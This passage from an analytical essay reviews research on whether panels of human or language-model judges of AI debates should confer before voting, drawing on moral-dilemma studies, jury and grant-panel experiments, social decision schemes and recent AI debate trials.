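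The team behind the Eiffel Tower experiment later gave live audiences moral questions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) analyzes data from 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires scenarios included an abortion after 20 weeks and parents who smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. Participants privately rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. The speakers told them there was no advantage in agreeing. Afterward, the Buenos Aires participants rated the scenarios again alone.

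Opinions were far apart at the start. Between 34 and 56 percent of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups were more likely to agree if the members with the highest and lowest ratings were unsure and the member in the middle was confident. People with moderate views were usually less confident, but 29 percent of those who rated an action 5 rated their confidence 8 or more. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they broker agreement by making each side's case to the other.

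The middle member's first rating had the most influence on the rating the group agreed on, especially if that member was confident. This alone doesn't show that the middle member brokered the agreement. If three people start at 2, 5 and 9, 5 is the obvious compromise even if the person who chose it never speaks. The link with confidence is better evidence of brokering, but the researchers couldn't assign confidence at random, and the groups that agreed may already have had more flexible members.

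Agreement in the group carried over into private opinions. In groups that agreed, each extra point in one extreme member's first rating was associated with about a third of a point more in the other extreme member's final rating. There was no such link in groups that failed to agree, or among 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without discussing them.

The group's average became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the discussions, became less extreme in 42.5 percent, and stayed the same in the rest. The moves toward the middle were larger, at 1.49 points against 1.11 for moves toward the extremes. Over all discussions, the net shift was about 0.2 points toward the middle, close to the average in the 21 Deliberative Polls, even though these groups had no briefing or moderator and talked for two minutes. Mixed groups may need fewer safeguards than advocates of Deliberative Polls suppose,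 at least to avoid polarizing on average.

A group can also become more extreme by adopting its middle member's rating. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle rating is 9. If they settle on 9, the group has polarized by 2.7 points, even if nobody wanted to outdo the others. Among groups that reached agreement, those with lopsided ratings were less likely to moderate than those with evenly spread ratings.

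People may underestimate how often moral discussions end in agreement. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs discuss moral issues face to face, and the pairs agreed more often than expected by people who only imagined the conversation.

### Alone, together and alone again

Groups can also endorse a moral judgment that their members don't hold in private. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, studied this with dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Approval of such choices is called utilitarian, after the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good.

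As Keshmirian describes in the dissertation, 73 people in 16 groups first rated 16 dilemmas alone, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 alone again. The researchers compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Group ratings compared with first private ratings | Second private ratings compared with first |
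|---|---|---|
| People want to look virtuous, so they stick to the rules in public | Less utilitarian | No change |
| Discussion makes people reason more carefully | More utilitarian | More utilitarian |
| Company reduces the stress of approving something harmful | More utilitarian | No change |

The results matched the third pattern. The odds of a higher rating were about 45 percent greater when people rated a dilemma as a group. Average private ratings did not change after the discussion, and the data favored no change over a change by about 16 to 1. Some individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions.

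In a second experiment, 70 people in 15 groups met by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire at each stage. Groups were again more utilitarian than individuals, and anxiety fell during and after the discussion. This fits the stress hypothesis, but participants had already read the dilemmas alone, so familiarity could also have calmed them.

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, points to a different explanation. It used a statistical model to separate how much people care about consequences, how much they care about moral rules, and how reluctant they are to act at all. Groups cared more about consequences than individuals did, but did not differ on the other two measures. If being in a group mainly made it easier to break a rule, groups would probably have cared less about rules.

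Utilitarian shifts differ from group polarization. If every panel that had to agree on a rating became more willing to accept harm for a larger benefit, averaging many panels would not cancel the error, because they would all shift the same way. The direction of the shift may depend on the kind of question, though. Keshmirian and Bonicalzi cite an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda in which people who discussed how to divide limited resources chose less utilitarian divisions that favored the worst off.

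These results support ending with a private ballot, since the shift in Keshmirian's first experiment disappeared once people answered alone. But private ballots don't always remove the group's influence on moral questions. In *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019), participants often went along with a group's moral judgment even when it violated a widely shared norm, and they generally came to agree with it privately too. They conformed more on ambiguous issues.

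LLM judges that confer may shift too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds. All six models became more willing to harm one person directly for the greater good, although GPT-4.1 did so only in threes. They did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. Copies of one model have no differences in values to discuss, so the conversation itself seems to have caused the shift. Human groups became more sensitive to consequences, whereas some of the models became less sensitive to moral rules and others more impartial between strangers and people they know. A company therefore can't assume a panel of models will err in the same way as a panel of people.

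### Five standards for a change of opinion

A shift on a factual question is good if it brings people closer to the truth, but on a contested value question, people may disagree about whether a panel improved because they are using different standards.

Imagine two panels that both start with ratings of 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10 for telling the parents. On the first panel, the judge who gave the 3 works at a shelter for runaways. She tells the others that most of the teenagers she meets left home because a parent hit them. The ratings fall to 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 and 7, so the average drops from 7 to 4 and the vote goes from 7–2 for telling to 6–3 against. A month later, the judges have half forgotten what she said, and their average is back up to 6.

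On the second panel, nobody mentions anything that isn't in the transcript. The judges learn that most of them favor telling, and they become more confident in that view. Their ratings become 3, 4, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10, which raises the average to 8 but leaves the vote at 7–2. Each of the seven has about the same influence on the others, and the ratings are unchanged a month later.

If 70 percent of the public would favor telling after reading the debate, the two panels compare as follows:

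| Standard | Shelter panel (7 to 4) | Agreeing panel (7 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new opinion closer to what people would think after full consideration? | Depends on whether the shelter's teenagers are typical | No particular reason to think so |
| Does the verdict match the public's prior opinion? | No | Yes |
| Does the new opinion last? | No | Yes |
| Does the change depend on something people learned? | Yes | No |
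| Did the judges influence each other equally? | No | Yes |

Advocates of conferring would probably prefer the first panel and advocates of independent voting the second, and each could cite a reasonable standard.

The most appealing standard in principle is how close judges come to their full-consideration attitudes, but nobody can apply it directly. The shelter worker's information is clearly relevant, yet she mostly meets teenagers who had reason not to go home. If the company told the judges how common violence is among all runaways and their ratings rose again, her story had probably misled them. People can also reach a better opinion for a bad reason. If the members of the second panel would rate telling at 9 after full consideration, their shift from 7 to 8 was an improvement, even though they learned only that others agreed.

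Fidelity to the public's prior opinion is easier to measure, because the company can compare the panel's verdict with a large independent vote. The company first has to decide whether "prior" means before or after people read the debate. If it means before, any debate that persuades people counts as a distortion, even when the judges vote independently. If it means after, only changes of opinion caused by conferring count as distortions. Under either definition, conferring can at best do no harm, so its advocates have no reason to accept this standard as neutral.

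Whether a judgment lasts can show whether people only went along with it. In Keshmirian's experiments, for example, members dropped their group's ratings within the same session. This test is less informative over longer periods, because people can forget a good reason, as the judges on the shelter panel did, or go on believing a false statistic for years. A company could ask its judges for another private rating the next day, with their own notes from the discussion in front of them. Anyone who returned to their old rating while remembering the reasons had probably given in to the group.

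Recorded shifts of opinion fail the standard of dependence on knowledge more often than any other. Learning did not predict changes of opinion among critics of immigration in Finland or in the online poll that Westwood studied. But people can have good reasons to change their minds about values without learning any facts. If we ask a judge who favors telling whether the model should also tell parents about a sixteen-year-old's pregnancy, she may be sure that it shouldn't but unable to explain the difference. That gives her a reason to reconsider, but her score on a quiz about runaways wouldn't reflect it. Conversely, a judge who hears ten true facts that all favor one side will do well on the quiz and may still be badly misled.

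Equal influence is a poor standard for intellective tasks, where the judge who spots the arithmetic error should persuade everyone. It is more attractive for values, since nobody's values have a better claim to count. Yet the shelter worker persuaded the others with experience they lacked, and the middle members in Buenos Aires may have had more influence only because their views lay between the others'. A fairer test is whether influence depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as sex, income or a loud voice. Luskin and colleagues and Siu ran tests of this kind on Deliberative Polls, but these tests need many groups. With a single panel, a researcher can't tell whether a judge was influential because of a good argument or a forceful personality.

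### Extremes and shared rooms

A shift isn't bad under any of the five standards simply because it ends near an extreme. Sunstein makes a similar concession about like-minded groups, which can develop views that a society has unjustly suppressed. He says mixed groups might never do so, because they tend to give the least weight to members of low status. A group in a slaveholding society that averaged 7 out of 10 against slavery and moved to 10 after talking would have polarized and been right. Sunstein adds that like-minded groups can breed fanaticism in the same way, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether a group has developed an unjustly suppressed view or become fanatical.

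Advocates of independent voting can accept all of this and still object to using such a group as a panel. The group against slavery was trying to persuade the public, but a panel's verdict is supposed to represent the public. If so, the result shouldn't depend on which judges share a room. Suppose the company recruits 90 judges and divides them into ten panels. If they vote independently, the division doesn't affect the total number of votes for telling. If they confer, swapping two judges between panels can change the total, even though the public, the debate and the 90 people are the same. The shelter worker might turn her own panel against telling while the other nine panels never hear what she knows.

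This objection doesn't show that the other panels were right. If her point is a good one, it is a pity that 81 judges missed it. The company could use some panels to look for considerations that the debaters overlooked, check the factual ones, and add them to the transcript. New judges could then vote independently on the expanded transcript, so the count would no longer depend on how judges were divided into rooms. However, someone would have to decide which points to add, and a written summary may be less moving, for better or worse, than hearing from a person who works with runaways.

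### What data could settle

Experiments could test several of these disagreements. Researchers could check whether judges who change their ratings on a value question can give a reason the next day, and whether the most influential judges tend to be those with relevant experience or those with high status. They could also divide similar judges into many panels and see whether the panels move in the same direction. If panels that started on opposite sides all moved toward keeping the teenager's secret, the makeup of each panel would be unlikely to explain the shift.

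No experiment can settle whether a verdict should represent what the public thinks now or what it would think after more reflection, or whether a judge who has lived through something should have more say about it than one who hasn't. The utilitarian shift raises both a factual question and a question of values. If researchers established beyond doubt that groups give more weight to consequences than individuals do, a utilitarian would take this as a sign that groups judge better. Someone who thinks the model must keep a confidence even when breaking it would do more good would take it as a sign that they judge worse.

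## How shifts of opinion become different verdicts

Most of the evidence on discussion concerns average opinions, but a company that asks nine judges whether its model should tell the parents will act on their verdict. A rating above 5 counts as a vote for telling them, so a judge who moves from 6 to 10 still casts the same vote, while one who moves from 4.9 to 5.1 switches sides. A panel can therefore polarize without changing its verdict, and small shifts across the threshold can reverse the verdict even if the panel doesn't polarize.

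### Two panels

Suppose that five judges rate telling a 4 and the other four rate it a 9. After talking, each has moved halfway toward the panel's average of 6.22:

- Before: five at 4 and four at 9 (average 6.22, with a 5–4 vote against telling)
- After: five at 5.11 and four at 7.61 (average 6.22, with a 9–0 vote for telling)

This is homogenization without polarization, yet a narrow vote against telling has become a unanimous vote for it. This could happen because four judges started strongly in favor and five mildly against, so the panel's average rating favored telling even though the majority opposed it. If the company used the average rating instead of counting votes, the result would favor telling both before and after the judges conferred.

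On another panel, six judges start at 6 and three at 4:

- Before: six at 6 and three at 4 (average 5.33, with a 6–3 vote for telling)
- After: six at 7 and three at 5.5 (average 6.5, with a 9–0 vote for telling)

This panel has polarized by more than a point, and the winning side's share of the vote has risen from 67 to 100 percent, but the verdict is the same.

Polarization rarely reverses verdicts, because it moves a panel's average away from the middle of the scale, where the dividing line is. A drift that moves every panel in the same direction reverses verdicts far more often. Suppose individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2, and 60 percent of the public would rate telling above 5. If discussion raised every judge's rating by one point, the chance of a verdict for telling would rise from 73 to about 96 percent.

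Homogenization falls in between. Under the same assumptions, a panel's average opinion and its majority are on opposite sides in about one panel in six. If discussion brought all nine judges to their panel's average, it would reverse the verdict only on those panels.

### Rewarding verdicts or vote shares

The change from 6–3 to 9–0 makes no difference to a company that only wants a yes or no, but it matters if the company trains its debaters on vote shares, as Kenton and colleagues do when they average eight votes from an LLM judge. The reward for the debater who argued for telling the parents would rise from 0.67 on the first ballot to 1 on the second, and its opponent's would fall from 0.33 to 0. A model trained to predict the panel's vote share would also learn that hardly anyone objects to telling the parents.

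Vote shares have an advantage over verdicts as a training signal because they register partial success. A debater who improves from two votes to four on a nine-person panel still loses, so a reward based on verdicts is the same for both performances. A company using verdicts from independent nine-person panels would need about one and a half times as many debates as one using vote shares to detect that a new argument had raised public support from 50 to 60 percent.

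Conferring can remove this advantage. If every panel ends up unanimous, the vote share is always 0 or 100 percent and contains no more information than the verdict. When 60 percent of the public is in favor, the average vote share of independent judges is 60 percent. If the judges confer and everyone joins their panel's initial majority, the average rises to 73 percent, even though no verdict has changed.

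### Social decision schemes

The psychologist James Davis worked out a general way to get from private opinions to group decisions in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). A social decision scheme specifies, for every way a group might be split at first, how likely it is to reach each verdict. For nine judges, let *p* be the share of the public that favors telling and let *d*(*k*) be the chance that a panel with *k* initial supporters of telling ends up favoring it. The overall chance of a verdict for telling is then the following sum, with *k* running from 0 to 9:

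P(tell) = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*) × *d*(*k*)

The factors before *d*(*k*) give the chance of drawing a panel with *k* supporters, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. Discussion affects only *d*(*k*).

With 60 percent of the public in favor, three possible schemes give very different results:

| First split (for–against) | Share of panels | Initial majority wins | Telling wins from four | Telling needs six |
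|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1.0% | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| 8–1 | 6.0% | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| 7–2 | 16.1% | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| 6–3 | 25.1% | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| 5–4 | 25.1% | Tell | Tell | Don't tell |
| 4–5 | 16.7% | Don't tell | Tell | Don't tell |
| Three or fewer for | 9.9% | Don't tell | Don't tell | Don't tell |
| Panels that favor telling | | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Chance that two panels disagree | | 39% | 18% | 50% |

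The top four rows add up to 48 percent. Adding the 5–4 panels brings the total to 73 percent, and adding the 4–5 panels brings it to 90 percent. Two panels disagree when one favors telling and the other doesn't. Under simple majority, this happens with probability 2 × 0.733 × 0.267, or 39 percent.

If discussion follows the simple majority scheme, a panel always reaches the same verdict it would have reached without conferring. The company would be paying for half an hour of discussion that only makes the vote more lopsided. Conferring changes verdicts only if the initial minority sometimes wins. For example, if telling needs six initial supporters to win, it loses slightly more than half the time, even though 60 percent of the public favors it.

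Real groups are less mechanical, so *d*(*k*) usually lies between 0 and 1. If the majority always prevailed except that telling won half of the panels on which it started with four supporters, telling would win 82 percent of all panels. If the exception were instead that telling lost half of the panels on which it started with five supporters, it would win 61 percent.

The scheme matters most when the public is closely divided, because more panels then start out at 5–4 or 4–5. These are the shares of panels that favor telling at different levels of public support:

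| Public support for telling | Initial majority wins | Telling wins from four | Telling needs six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| 70% | 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% | 99.7% | 91% |

In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) review which schemes fit real groups and find the most support for majority schemes, particularly for political, ethical and aesthetic questions. Kerr also found that larger factions lost some of their advantage when groups discussed less important issues, perhaps because people cared less about getting their way.

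Under a majority scheme, as under an independent majority vote, the more popular side wins a larger share of groups than of individuals. Kerr and colleagues give the example of the 1992 US presidential election, in which a lead of 6 percentage points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college. Panel verdicts can therefore look much more one-sided than public opinion even if no one's views become more extreme.

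Davis's approach can't show why a side wins. Four supporters of telling might regularly convert five opponents because they have better reasons or because they are more stubborn, and *d*(4) would be the same either way. Kerr and colleagues point out that biasing information can change the scheme as well as the first ballot. If a debater tells a tragic story about a runaway, more judges may start out in favor of telling, and those who do may find it easier to win over the rest.

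### Why a minority might win

Differences in strength of feeling alone can make a scheme lopsided. Suppose that on a panel of nine, supporters of telling rate it a 9, opponents rate it a 4, and everyone moves halfway to the panel's average. With three supporters, the average is 5.67 and the opponents end up at 4.83, still against. With four, the opponents end up at 5.11 and vote for telling, so telling wins. If supporters rate telling only a 6 and opponents rate it a 1, telling needs six supporters under the same rule.

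When judges vote independently, one who barely favors telling counts the same as one who feels strongly about it, but discussion can give those with strong feelings more influence. Advocates of conferring might welcome this if the judges with strong opinions have thought longer about the question. But people can also feel strongly because they have heard only one side, and a company that wants each citizen to count equally has reason to object.

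A shared view of who bears the burden of proof can have a similar effect. Criminal law puts that burden on the prosecution, and in mock jury experiments, a faction that favors acquittal is more likely to prevail than an equally large faction that favors conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, pooled earlier studies and found this leniency asymmetry in a variety of experiments. They then formed four-person groups with two jurors on each side, and found the asymmetry equally among students and other members of the community.

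Another experiment varied the legal standard. Groups split 2–2 tended toward acquittal when the instructions required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but favored neither side when the instructions only asked which had the stronger evidence. Other participants, working alone, wrote down arguments for both verdicts and did not become more lenient, so discussion seems to have mattered as well as the standard.

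Whoever writes a panel's instructions could create the same asymmetry, perhaps by accident. If the company tells its judges that the model should break a confidence only when the case for doing so is clear, a judge who is unsure has a reason to side with those who oppose breaking it. Some judges would follow the instruction even if they voted independently, but in a discussion the opponents can also cite it to persuade others. Neutral wording may not prevent the asymmetry if most people already assume that secrets should be kept by default.

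The strength of the asymmetry in real trials is less clear. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) write in *Explaining Jury Verdicts* that laboratory research suggests juries with an initial majority of at least two thirds usually adopt its verdict, while the others generally acquit or fail to agree. Two thirds of a nine-person panel is six, so this resembles the scheme in which one side needs six supporters. But Devine and colleagues found no evidence of a leniency bias in 79 criminal trials in Indiana.

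Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that how researchers coded the data in such field studies tends to hide the asymmetry. When they corrected for this in three studies, the asymmetry reappeared, though it was weaker than in the laboratory. They suggest that real trials more often have strong evidence on one side, whereas experimenters choose close cases. Contested value questions are more like the experimenters' cases, so the laboratory results may be the better guide to how much a burden of proof would matter on a panel.

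MacCoun (2012), in *The Burden of Social Proof*, extends the idea beyond courts. People in a disagreement, on this account, share some sense of how unpopular a position must become before its holders should give it up. If *s* is the share of the group on the other side, the chance that someone switches is:

P(switch) = *m* / (1 + e^(−*c*(*s* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the threshold, *c* measures how clear the threshold is to everyone, and *m* is the highest chance of switching that the situation allows. Suppose the threshold is one half and *m* is 1. If the threshold is very clear (*c* = 25), a judge has an 80 percent chance of switching when five of the nine disagree with that judge, and a 20 percent chance when four do. If it is vague (*c* = 5), the chances are 57 and 43 percent. So on a closely split panel, one extra supporter gives a side a much larger advantage when the norm of majority rule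 is clear than when it is vague.

### Punitive damages

The largest study of the difference between private judgments and group verdicts concerns punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman describe an experiment with 3,048 citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, in more than 500 six-person juries. Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases. Jurors watched a video, read the case and privately recorded either a dollar award or a punishment rating from 0 to 8. They then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Afterward they repeated the private judgment and the deliberation using the other kind of answer.

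The figures below group the cases by the size of the juries' awards. The dollar amounts are averages of the median award in each case:

| Cases | Rating by individuals → juries | Award by individuals → juries |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | 5.06 → 5.36 | $750,000 → $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 → 4.81 | $380,000 → $800,000 |
| Five with the lowest awards | 1.84 → 1.54 | $25,000 → $30,000 |

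The ratings show group polarization, or at least a similar choice shift, since these are joint verdicts. High ratings rose and low ratings fell, but the shifts were small and mostly away from the middle of the scale. If a rating above 4 had counted as a vote for severe punishment, the average would have crossed that line in only one of the 15 cases, which involved an airbag that opened unexpectedly.

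Dollar awards rose much more. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the published version of the study, reports that 27 percent of juries that awarded damages chose an amount at least as high as the highest figure any member had privately proposed. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade attribute this "severity shift" to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which people find it easier to argue persuasively for a higher award than a lower one.

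The study, which Hedden also uses, found that discussion made the dollar awards less predictable but left the punishment ratings about as predictable as before. The study therefore doesn't show that deliberation makes verdicts more erratic in general, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

The working paper tested predictability by drawing one jury at random for each of the 15 cases, drawing a second set the same way, and correlating the two sets. The correlation was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollars. Squaring these figures shows that differences between cases explain almost half of the variation in ratings but only 6 percent of the variation in dollars.

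The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 2.00 for individuals to 2.37 for juries, which seems to support the broader claim. But these figures combine all 15 cases, and juries distinguished more sharply between serious and minor misconduct than individuals did. A rough calculation from the case averages suggests that differences between cases explain a little over half of the variance both before and after discussion, so juries' ratings depended on the case about as much as individuals' ratings did.

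Even for dollars, the added unpredictability came mainly from higher awards. A dollar scale has no upper limit, so disagreements tend to grow with the amounts. Schkade and colleagues found that the spread of awards grew with the average award in nearly the same way for individuals and juries. In a case about a child who swallowed allergy medicine, the middle 80 percent of awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million for individuals and from $1 million to $50 million for juries. The juries' range was much wider in dollars but narrower in proportion, since its top was 50 times its bottom, compared with 200 times for individuals.

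Juries that agreed on how severely to punish often disagreed on the dollar amount. Among juries that gave a rating of 4, labeled "substantial" on the scale, the middle 80 percent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million. This gives a company a reason to ask for ratings on a scale with a fixed top and labeled points. If it instead asked how many dollars of harm a broken confidence does, two panels could agree about the teenager and still give very different answers.

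### Agreement within panels and between them

Grant review provides another test of repeatability. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and assigned them to four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25. Three panel members first scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel discussed the best-scoring half, and all members then gave final scores.

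The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within panels | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.231 | −0.052 |

After discussion, reviewers agreed much more with others on their own panel, but the panels agreed less with each other. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. Three panels initially gave one application scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3, and after discussion they gave it 4.7, 3.0 and 2.0.

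Pier and colleagues think that each panel developed its own idea of what the scores meant. In one discussion, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5, although nobody had learned anything new about the application. Judges of the running-away debate could similarly decide together that a 7 means only mild support. Unless they also reinterpreted the middle of the scale, this would affect the average rating more than the verdict, because the dividing line is at 5.

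The study's scoring procedure probably exaggerates the contrast. Before the final scoring, the three assigned reviewers announced their scores, and the other members were supposed to stay within the range of those scores or say publicly that they were going outside it. This rule alone would produce some agreement within panels.

Each panel also discussed only the applications it had scored well. One application received first scores of 2.0, 3.3, 4.0 and 4.7 from the four panels, and only the panels that gave it 2.0 and 3.3 discussed it, so the comparison started from a gap of 1.3 points instead of 2.7. This selection makes the panels look more similar before discussion than they were, so regression to the mean could explain part of the later widening. With only 12 applications, the widening could also be due to chance (p = 0.051).

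Other grant studies give less reason to think that discussion drives panels apart, but they don't show that it reliably brings them together. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that, in a large set of European Union applications, agreement among reviewers was high both before and after they met, so discussion had little disagreement to reduce.

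Agreement within a panel after its members confer is poor evidence that another panel would reach the same verdict. If 60 percent of the public favors telling, 1 percent of independent panels will vote 9–0 for it, compared with 73 percent of conferring panels whose members always join the initial majority.

If a company randomly assigns some panels to confer and others to vote independently, it can also compare how often panels within each group contradict one another. But low disagreement is not enough to recommend a procedure. If telling needed only one supporter to win, almost all panels would reach the same verdict, whatever most of their members had thought beforehand.

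A company that also keeps sealed first ballots can estimate its own social decision scheme by recording how often panels with each initial split end up favoring telling. Estimating that rate for 4–5 panels to within about ten percentage points would take around 100 of them. If the company drew panels at random from a public that was 60 percent in favor, it would need about 600 panels to get 100 that split 4–5, so it would save money by using the first ratings to assemble closely split panels.

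## Experiments with panels that judge AI debates

Most evidence about conferring comes from juries, polls and laboratory groups that did not involve AI debates. An exception is the work of Carro and colleagues, in which some judges discussed an AI debate about a little-known development in science or technology after reading it. These debates were about factual claims, so the results don't directly show whether the nine citizens should confer about the teenager. But they give some idea of how much a short discussion adds once people have read both sides, and of how LLM judges behave when they confer.

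### People who confer after a debate

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of competing claims on ten topics. One pair has the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false claim that the government only supported research into them before giving up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Across five experiments, 507 people each read one debate or questioned a single AI adviser.

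The experiment on conferring used a vote-discuss-vote design. Judges chose a claim privately before the debate, again after it, and a third time after a text chat. Each chat had two to four judges and lasted 3 to 10 minutes. A researcher moderated lightly, posting neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and the judges didn't have to agree.

Of the 127 judges, 66 (52.0 percent) were right before the debate, 80 (63.0 percent) after it and 79 (62.2 percent) after conferring. Only 13 judges changed their answer while conferring, six to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. With so few changes, the true effect of conferring on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about five.

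The judges' average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100 during the chat, although their accuracy stayed the same. Pritchard and Keenan saw the same thing in mock jurors.

Conferring may have added so little because the judges had little to tell each other. The researchers deliberately chose topics that few people know about, so most judges knew only what the debaters had told them. The groups in Buenos Aires improved their estimates in just a minute, but their members had some knowledge of their own to combine. Nine citizens discussing a runaway would also have relevant experience, and more time to share it.

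In another experiment, the researchers replaced the other people in the chat with two LLMs, each arguing for one of the claims. The human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a difference of three people out of 105.

### Did voting do better?

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any procedure with several human judges. These are the shares of right answers:

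| | Before the debate | After the debate | After conferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferring (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | n/a |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | n/a |

The researchers formed the voting groups after the experiments were over, by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate, so the members never knew they were in a group. Some of these people came from the conferring experiments, and for them the researchers used the answers they gave before the chat. This is a reasonable way to simulate independent voting, since independent voters need no contact with each other. The comparison with conferring is harder to defend, because the researchers scored conferring per person and voting per group.

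When individual judges improve from below 50 percent accuracy to above it, a majority vote magnifies the improvement. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If a debate raises individual accuracy from 45.3 to 58.3 percent, the majority's accuracy rises from 43.0 to 62.3 percent, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues report. The 13-point gain also matches their data, in which 19.9 percent of the individual judges in these groups switched to the right answer and 6.9 percent to the wrong one. So the 19-point gain from voting is probably a 13-point gain from reading the debate, magnified by majority rule. The judges who went on to confer had gained 11 points from reading their debates.

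The voting groups also started lower, which left them more room to improve, and the final scores are close. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of 72 groups (65%), and simple majority voting did so in 45 (63%). With so few groups, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The fairest test compares the same people before and after they conferred. Of these people, 80 were right before and 79 after. Conferring took time and brought no measurable benefit on these claims, but this doesn't show that voting without conferring is more accurate. Testing that would require comparing majority votes from panels that conferred with majority votes from panels that didn't.

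Some evidence supports weighting votes by confidence on factual questions. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3 percent of all answers were right, compared with 75.0 percent of answers given with a confidence of 85 or more. But in the teenager's case, weighting would give more say to judges who feel certain, and nobody can check whether their certainty is justified.

Carro and colleagues considered using subjective questions but decided against it. They reasoned that debate might change people's minds on such questions, but that this would not necessarily mean their judgment had improved. They plan to study these questions separately, with other measures.

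### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

A panel drawn from the public will include people with opposing beliefs, and a debate could harden those beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Each person questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, then individually judged factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among people with mainstream views and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among skeptics.

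Rahman and colleagues highlight a 15-point advantage of debate for judges with mainstream views, but the comparison is with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. About half of the advantage comes from the adviser lowering these judges' accuracy from 63.4 to 56.0 percent. Skeptics improved with both debate and the adviser, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

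Carro and colleagues also found that debate improved people's accuracy whether their initial belief about the general topic was true or false. Accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who began with a false belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among those who began with the true belief.

So a good debate can correct people on factual questions even if they never talk to each other. It is less clear how a debate should affect the starting beliefs of someone judging the teenager's case, because putting a child's safety before the child's trust is not a factual error like doubting that supersonic aircraft exist.

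### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues ran similar experiments with LLM judges. These models often picked the right claim before seeing a debate; Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85 percent of the time without further instructions. To create disagreement, the researchers told some judges to answer as someone who holds the true general belief and others as someone who holds the false one.

Panels had three or seven judges, and one of the two beliefs always led by one judge. The true belief led in about half of the panels. A panel that followed its majority would be right about half the time, so a score near 50 percent doesn't mean that the models were guessing.

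Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed five models from three companies and gave each judge a demographic profile. After reading the debate, the judges shared their main points, replied to each other and gave a final answer:

| Panel | Unit scored | Before conferring | After conferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, consensus required | Panel | 49.0% | 44.0% |
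| Three uniform judges | Judge | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges | Judge | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | Judge | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | Judge | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the changes in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Uniform panels that voted without conferring ended at 53.8 percent with three judges and 56.3 percent with seven.

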